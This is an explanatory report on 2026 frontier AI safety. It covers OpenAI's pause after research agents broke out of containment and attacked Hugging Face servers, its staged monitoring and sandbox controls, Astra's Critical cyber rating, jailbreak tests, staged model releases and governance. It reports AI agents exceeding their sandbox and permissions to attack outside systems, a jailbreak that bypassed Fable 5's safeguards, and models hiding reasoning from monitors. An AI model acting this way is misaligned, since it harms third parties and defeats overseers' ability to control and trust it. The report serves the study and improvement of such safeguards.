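The incident also exposed two gaps in how frameworks measure risk. First, OpenAI's rule about wide internal use might not have covered this model, because only a few staff members used it. But they launched tests involving tens of thousands of agents, so the number of human users was a poor guide to the risk. Second, capability ratings can understate the risk if testers rate only what one agent can do alone. These agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and OpenAI acknowledges that this took them well beyond what any one of them might have achieved. A model could therefore test below a capability threshold when run as a single agent but cross it when many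 agents work together.

### The pause and the first doubts about Astra

OpenAI began by stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored them one at a time, as each met stricter controls. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, including some training for Astra, its next major model.

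OpenAI has repeatedly pointed out that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, however, agents running on a closely related model used material left over from the earlier break-ins to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training, which may well matter because later training shapes much of how a model behaves. Still, Astra was more closely connected to these events than the public announcements suggest.

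On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which broadly means the ability to attack well-defended systems without human guidance. It paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also strengthened the encryption of the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

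Eleven days later, many Astra workloads still did not meet the new standard. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold because the company wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs first. It restarted the large run on 28 August, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

### What the new safeguards cost

OpenAI's new rules require stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes. OpenAI assumes that an agent will sometimes break into one machine or service, and it designed the network controls so that this alone should not get the agent onto the internet. In July, one compromised server was enough for an agent to reach the internet.

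The monitoring system works in stages, like the classifiers that screen customers' requests. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

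OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, although this varies a lot between workloads. Inference is the computation used to run a model, as distinct from the computation that adjusts its weights.

How much compute monitoring adds to a whole training run depends on how much of the run is inference. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which is all inference. If inference made up 70 percent of a run's compute (an invented figure), monitoring would raise the total compute by 14 percent (0.7 × 0.2). A company with fixed hardware would then get about 12 percent less training done in the same time.

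That is a large overhead for a company in a race, and far more than the roughly 1 percent Anthropic estimates for its newest classifiers. It is probably higher partly because a monitor has to follow an agent through a long series of actions. An overhead this large gives a company a permanent reason to exempt whatever looks safe. OpenAI made such a judgment before July, when it left the monitors off the tests that went wrong.

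OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So even when everything works, up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause.

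A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July to stop the agents before they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server, because they had first extracted confidential data from one about eleven and a half hours earlier. An hour might not be fast enough for more capable agents, and OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

The change of default probably matters more than the speed. In June the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule a run stops unless they can show that nothing is wrong. The new rule helps only if the system rates the alert as severe, and it still relies on people who may be reluctant to interrupt an expensive experiment at night.

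OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch the next incident.

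OpenAI also found that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. Its models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. This is reassuring about the product, but testing remains a problem because a company has to remove some of those safeguards to find out the most a model can do. It must then rely on containment and monitoring.

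### The Critical rating and the release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the benchmark's material had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led trials, Astra also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

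This is much stronger evidence than a high score on exam questions, because the model did something very close to what the threshold describes. It also shows that a cyber threshold can be fairly easy to apply once a model has clearly passed it.

OpenAI judged at the same time that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Part of its evidence was a set of cyber jailbreak tests in which Astra's own training led it to refuse 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

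An attacker can try again, however. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also uses classifiers, treats accounts that look risky more strictly, and has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock.

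The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company designed one fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so low scores for those models were unsurprising. If the cyber tests used similar prompts, some of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI tried to limit a related problem in the fixed set by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training.

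Other tests checked whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor.

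A model may recognize a test modeled on a famous recent incident, so a result of zero needs careful interpretation. Six days after release, OpenAI revised this part of the system card to explain how the test relates to Astra's training and to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The coding simulation result may be more useful because it is less favorable.

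OpenAI also began requiring new versions of Astra to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff can use them as coding agents. This works much like a rule for releasing models to customers, but it applies earlier.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubts. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

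### Did the framework cause the pause?

OpenAI has explained the pause in slightly different ways. Its September post describes a two-week pause in training that followed the Hugging Face incident and gave the company time to harden its infrastructure. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its written announcement that month named both the incident and the early evidence about Astra.

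The incident probably caused the two-week pause, and the framework probably caused the later restrictions on Astra. OpenAI started shutting down research runs in July, before it had announced any doubt about Astra's rating. The model behind the break-in was an internal prototype, and the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misaligned behavior that could have required a pause. OpenAI would probably have stopped some training even without the framework. The restrictions of 7 August, by contrast, followed from a rating, and OpenAI imposed them while it was still unsure. Both the incident and the framework seem to have caused the hold on the largest run.

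The sequence of events makes it hard to know how the framework would have performed on its own. By August OpenAI had already paused training once, moved staff onto security work and begun rebuilding its research systems. This made slowing Astra much easier than it would have been in a normal month, with a launch approaching and no break-in to respond to. According to Forlini, this was also the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, so there is no earlier case to compare it with.

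OpenAI improvised much of what it did during the pause. The framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, but the company was still deciding what those safeguards should be when it needed them. Between 7 August and 1 September, it set stricter requirements, applied them and judged them sufficient. Meanwhile, it announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

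Some improvisation was unavoidable because nobody in 2023 could have specified the right sandbox for a model like Astra. A detailed rule from that year might even have done harm by directing effort to the wrong place. But OpenAI had had a Critical threshold for cybersecurity for more than two and a half years, and in that time it could have decided who could authorize restarting a run, what evidence they would need and which tests had to be monitored. In its technical report, OpenAI promises severity levels that trigger a response and clearer authority over pausing and restarting work, both of which a company can define before it knows what an emergency will look like.

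The framework still deserves some credit. It gave OpenAI a reason to act on doubt, despite the real sacrifice involved, and a public standard that made the decision newsworthy. Without the term "Critical", the delay to Astra's launch might have seemed routine.

### What outsiders could check

The best outside evidence about the incident comes from Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

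The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the earlier warnings during training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or the planned fixes. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. They could therefore establish much about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

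OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the report therefore should not be called independent. That objection goes too far, because the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, and the report is critical of the company's models. But Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Readers can therefore trust what the report contains but have reason to be more cautious about omissions.

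The most important omission from OpenAI's technical report is its employees' reasoning. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the report for including essentially none of it. Anyone judging OpenAI's safety practices would want to know why the on-call staff let the run continue in June, and what the team that noticed the problem in May did next. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled those signals.

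Outsiders had less information about Astra. OpenAI promised in August to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model's capabilities, but OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were good enough, both for resuming development and for release. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A standing arrangement like that would at least prevent the company under investigation from choosing the dates.

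### Training on a model's written reasoning

OpenAI's monitoring depends heavily on reading what a model writes as it reasons, and training can make that evidence less reliable. If a monitor catches a model planning to cheat and the model is then trained not to have such thoughts, the training may remove the warning without stopping the cheating, because it can respond only to what the model writes down. A fall in alerts could then mean either that the model is behaving better or that the monitor is detecting less of its misbehavior. Pachocki told reporters in August that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this risk.

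Companies have also accidentally applied training pressure to their models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that AI graders could see the models' reasoning in some training runs for recent models, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Anthropic had made similar mistakes with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The damage to a company's safety argument depends on how much the argument relies on reading the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic relied on it relatively little in its risk reports. Such mistakes could do much more damage to OpenAI's safety argument, because OpenAI requires this kind of monitoring for its most capable models.

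Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem, because a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning can look the same as one that had nothing to leave out. Companies therefore need to record which graders could see the reasoning and check those records during the training run. A framework that sets conditions only for the finished model does not cover such checks.

### Concern among the companies' own staff

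The break-ins also worried people who build these models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, saying researchers were concerned because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic said the most senior employees were the most concerned, according to Fortune (September 2026). He believed researchers still had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behavior.

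These are opinions reported in the news, which are weaker evidence than a published test, but they fit with other evidence from the same year. Axios reported that UK AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its cyber tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic as a company sounded more confident, saying in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim was bold because Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Its staff were also using Model 2 heavily at the time. Customers had no access to the model and so could not misuse it, but if the safeguards failed, Anthropic's own systems would be the first at risk.

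## Releasing a model in stages

Even after good tests, a company can't be sure how people will use its model. Releasing the model in stages lets the company learn from a small group of users first. OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote realistic paragraphs of text.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, so in February 2019 it published only a small version. At first it just withheld the rest, and it adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released the full model with its code and weights on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

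Each stage was a model with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, than the one before. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the four model sizes.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

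OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) presents the gaps between releases as time to study risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI gave four research groups both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell studied how easily the model's text fooled people, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognize text from fine-tuned versions of the model. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute examined what extremists could do with the model.

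The results were mixed. In one Cornell experiment, 72 percent of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and thought the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public.

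Some researchers called GPT-2's staged release a publicity stunt. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. A few developers followed that example, including Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

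Companies can still learn from how OpenAI used its partners. The partners studied the model OpenAI was about to release, so their findings bore directly on whether to release it. OpenAI also said beforehand that a partner's finding, or misuse of the 774-million version, might change its plans. But it never said how bad a finding would have to be, and the Middlebury result, which sounds like a reason to wait, did not stop the release. OpenAI also judged the last stage by comparing it with the one before. If a company accepts any stage that looks only slightly worse than the previous one, the total risk can grow a lot without the company ever finding a reason to stop.

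The case is less useful as an example of how to control access, because OpenAI published weights at every stage. It could not see what people did with their copies, so the lack of evidence of misuse was weak reassurance. It also could not have reversed any stage that went badly.

### What a company can take back

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, later ordered a wider range of release options from fully closed to fully open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). The more open the release, the easier it is for outsiders to study the model and the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. The table shows what a company can reverse at each point. It omits gradual release, which is on Solaiman's list, because that is a way of moving between the other options.

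| Access | What outsiders get | What the company can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the model exists | The model, but not any damage it has already done |
| Hosted, for vetted users | Answers through the company's service, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Any user's access, but not the answers they saved |
| Hosted, for everyone | Answers with full safeguards | One ability or the whole model, at the cost of disrupting customers |
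| Downloadable weights | A copy to run and modify | Only future downloads from its own site |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Nothing that people have already copied |

A company that hosts its model can cut off a user's access, but it can't take back what the user already got from the model. A hacker who got a working exploit keeps it after the company closes the account, and a competitor can keep thousands of answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Vetted users can also share passwords or let somebody watch their screen. Solaiman still considers vetting worthwhile because it adds a barrier.

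### Once the weights are public

A model's weights are files that run without contacting the company that made them. If the company takes down its download page, existing copies still work and their owners can share them. Very large models need more computing power than most people own, but anyone can rent it.

A model can move to the next stage of release by accident as well as by decision. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later, which ended the hosted stage early.

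Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the main protection against misuse is to withhold the weights. A developer that plans to publish them therefore has to decide whether to do so based on what the model can do without safeguards. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, took this approach in the framework it issued in February 2025. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta keeps it in-house unless it can reduce the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta stops developing it.

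The word "uniquely" makes this partly a test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. This is sensible because withholding weights achieves little when equally good ones are free online. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so the company also needs a fixed one, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds.

### Mythos for defenders, Fable for everyone

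In April 2026 Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model would go first to those who could repair such flaws. Anthropic named eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to check their own systems and open-source code, and Anthropic covered up to $100 million of the cost.

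Anthropic also said it would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers before it released a model this capable to the public. It planned to try them first on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm.

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, provided they met its security requirements. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for general release. One week later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a general release and called the safeguards "robust enough".

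The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the first called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and the ones Anthropic launched were strong but crude. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable passes requests about biology, chemistry and hacking, as well as suspected distillation, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had some evidence that the blocking worked, since outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. However, UK AISI had made progress toward one in a short first attempt.

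Splitting one model into two versions let Anthropic decide separately about access to each ability. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the safeguards on hacking. Anthropic planned a separate program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking ones, since a vaccine researcher, for example, doesn't need help with hacking.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all customers.

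The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had begun to return a few days earlier for a set of US organizations.

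Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. In August it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users get only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, so a customer can benefit from the model but can't direct it at a target. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of those levels. By November, about seven months after choosing the first users itself, Anthropic was inviting applications from both security teams and life scientists on its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

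### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI had started taking applications earlier, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks such as penetration testing, as The Stack reported. OpenAI described the tiers as follows in late November:

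| Level | Who can have it | Vetting | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | None for cybersecurity | General models with full safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations doing defensive work | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key; OpenAI reviews each organization's abilities and plans | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
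| Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

The standard safeguards stay in place after approval until the user turns on the reduced ones. This limits the damage if someone takes over an approved account used for ordinary work, though a thief who knows about the setting could also turn it on. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI says no contract or purchase guarantees access.

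Astra went through these tiers in an unusual order. It was available first to a limited set of Daybreak organizations and, days later, to paying customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI had said on 1 September that Daybreak Blue users would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities after the first testers, but nearly three months later they still had the model only with standard safeguards. They also had GPT-6.2 Sol only with standard safeguards, even though they had reduced refusals on the older GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI may have good reasons for the delay, but it never said what evidence it would need before opening the next stage, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards fell short or the work was slow.

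OpenAI also lets approved security companies build these models into products for their own clients, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports. These products reach many more defenders than OpenAI could vet itself, but OpenAI depends on those companies to know who their clients are.

### Planning the stages

A company can avoid some of these problems by writing down the stages before the first one begins. The table gives a possible plan for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack.

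| Stage | Users | Evidence needed to go on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Staff | Containment and monitoring work during real projects | The model acts outside its task |
| Restricted | Maintainers of critical software and independent testers | Maintainers are clearing the backlog of serious flaws; safeguards for the public survive skilled attack | An intruder takes over an account, or a user attacks systems without permission |
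| General, with hacking blocked | Everyone | Not applicable if the weights stay private | A jailbreak unlocks abilities that other tools lack |
| Open weights | Everyone, permanently | The model is well below the threshold with its safeguards removed | None, because the company cannot go back |

The first users should be people who can fix the problems the model finds, and some of them should also be free to criticize the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still made these choices themselves, though the US government was involved in some of Anthropic's.

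Each additional organization with access might fix a flaw, but it also gives attackers another account to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of an account. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50). With 200 it is 87 percent, so a company with that many partners should expect a theft and plan how to detect it. Companies require security keys before granting access because this risk grows with the number of partners.

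Evidence from one stage does not automatically apply to the next. A company picks its first users because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so six months without incidents among them is almost no evidence of what criminals would do. Their experience does show how useful the model is, how often it misbehaves when the user is not malicious, and how fast people can repair the flaws it finds. Evidence about criminals has to come from testers who attack the safeguards, or from a weaker public model with the same safeguards, as Anthropic intended in April.

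The company also has to keep records to learn from how people use the model. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Mythos-class models, including Fable, because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. Business customers had reason to dislike this requirement, and Anthropic has since started work on monitoring that leaves the data in the customer's own systems.

The company should also settle when it will withdraw a model, because the people who find a jailbreak and the people who must respond to it will often disagree about how serious it is. After the June suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale with four criteria:

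- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon finding would score low on at least the first of these, if Anthropic's tests are right. In that case, Anthropic could fix the classifier and leave the model running. If a universal jailbreak gave beginners the skills of an expert, Anthropic could send all hacking questions to a weaker model within minutes, and suspend the whole model if that failed. The company has to prepare these partial steps in advance. In June, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it had no way to cut off only the people the order named.

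Defenders now need more time to fix flaws than to find them. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and patching them. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security, then running on a weaker model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that pace, patching 10,000 would take about 14 weeks, but Fable 5 came out only nine weeks after Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the two groups of users and their flaws differ. Still, it suggests that the next stage of a release should depend on how many flaws have been repaired, rather than on a date or the number found.

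### Is the delay worth it?

Mythos Preview found serious flaws in OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg, and their maintainers patched these flaws before the public could use a model of its class. This is the best evidence for staging. GPT-2's staged release produced some useful research but nothing comparable, since society had no list of specific weaknesses to fix. Staging seems particularly useful against hacking because it gives defenders time to fix specific flaws. The equivalent repairs for biological weapons, such as vaccines and better detection, take far longer than a few months.

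Unequal access is the most obvious drawback. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need such access, but as of June it had admitted about 200 organizations, well under 1 percent of them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI has conceded its limits on Astra will stop some legitimate defensive work.

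Those numbers overstate the harm where many people share the same software. Repairing a flaw in the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs the update, whether or not they had access to Mythos. A hospital that relies on old, custom-built programs gains much less, because none of the chosen partners is checking its code. This is a reason to give early access to security firms that serve small organizations, as well as to the largest software makers.

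Commercial motives are harder to judge. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by DeepLearning.AI, compares Mythos with GPT-2 and says Anthropic's caution has "elements of a publicity stunt" but may be justified. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is certainly good advertising. Companies also stage releases for ordinary business reasons. For example, Anthropic limited Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it was unsure it could meet demand. But Mythos Preview found real software flaws, which maintainers fixed, so in this case the danger was more than a marketing claim. A company's motives matter less if it publishes what evidence it would need to move to the next stage, because outsiders can then object if that evidence appears and the company still doesn't widen access.

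The strongest objection is that rivals will soon release the same ability. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical threshold less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic benefits from urgency, so its forecast deserves some suspicion, but GPT-2's history also suggests that others catch up quickly, with more than five replications in about six months.

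Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can restrict them after release. In Anthropic's June tests, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes its models' weights. The flaws were simple, so the result is little evidence of how far open-weight models trail Mythos on hard attacks. But it does show that a company gains nothing by restricting the search for simple flaws, which anyone can already do with an open-weight model.

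Even a short lead can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every eight weeks. A nine-week head start lets them fix about 54 percent before attackers have a similar model, and a six-month head start about 90 percent. Because most of the benefit comes early, a company whose rivals are six months behind should quickly get the model to many defenders, and it has little to gain from a restricted stage that lasts for years. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, the company should review its restrictions, because they then mostly inconvenience honest users.

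## Who decides, what is published and who checks

Testing a model, judging its safeguards and widening access to it all end with someone deciding whether to go ahead. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes or delegates that decision and is also responsible for the company's revenue, which creates a conflict of interest. Both companies use advisers, boards and publication to limit this conflict.

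### The path of a decision

Anthropic makes its broadest assessments in its Risk Reports. The company's own experts draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can proceed. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy.

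After the two executives approve the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it along with the internal criticism. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when its case relies heavily on marginal risk, the comparison with other companies' models. Requiring extra approval then is sensible, because a company under pressure can nearly always cite a rival's models to support its case.

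OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a standing group of leaders from across the company, reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

The group has little power of its own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the same leadership appoint the group's members and chair and make decisions without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to review one before the release. Anthropic's policy doesn't spell out a power of reversal for its own board. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but doesn't promise to say whether the group disagreed.

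The advisers also depend on the staff who prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework assigns duties to the advisory group and the leadership, so a reorganization would not necessarily breach the framework even if it left fewer people to do the testing.

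Google's framework assigns the decision to an "appropriate governance function" but doesn't name it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether safety researchers or product managers make the final decision, or whom to hold responsible for a bad one. Naming the body wouldn't give an attacker any useful information.

### What an outsider can read

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. The card is most useful when compared with the previous one. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cyber tests had made the company less certain. But developers choose which tests to run and how much detail to give.

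A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models together, and any internal ones that add significant new risks. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and report where its practice departed from what the previous report described. This last requirement is probably the most valuable, because it makes the company check its own earlier claims. The August 2026 disclosure about unfiltered contractor conversations is an example.

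Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade itself on them openly. It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it failed to reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

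Those are easy goals to grade, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without making anything safer. Anthropic also plans to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Progress on that goal would be much more informative, because Anthropic could work hard and still fail.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page description of its models as of 15 July, on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the verdict on automated research was "low", but held with less conviction than before, because models had saturated Anthropic's best tests of research tasks.

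The most elaborate argument concerns misalignment. Anthropic separates harmful tendencies it knows about from unknown ones, and divides the unknown ones into those that would appear in many situations and those that would appear only in particular contexts. The total risk is then a sum over these three groups:

risk = Σ (chance the tendency exists × harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

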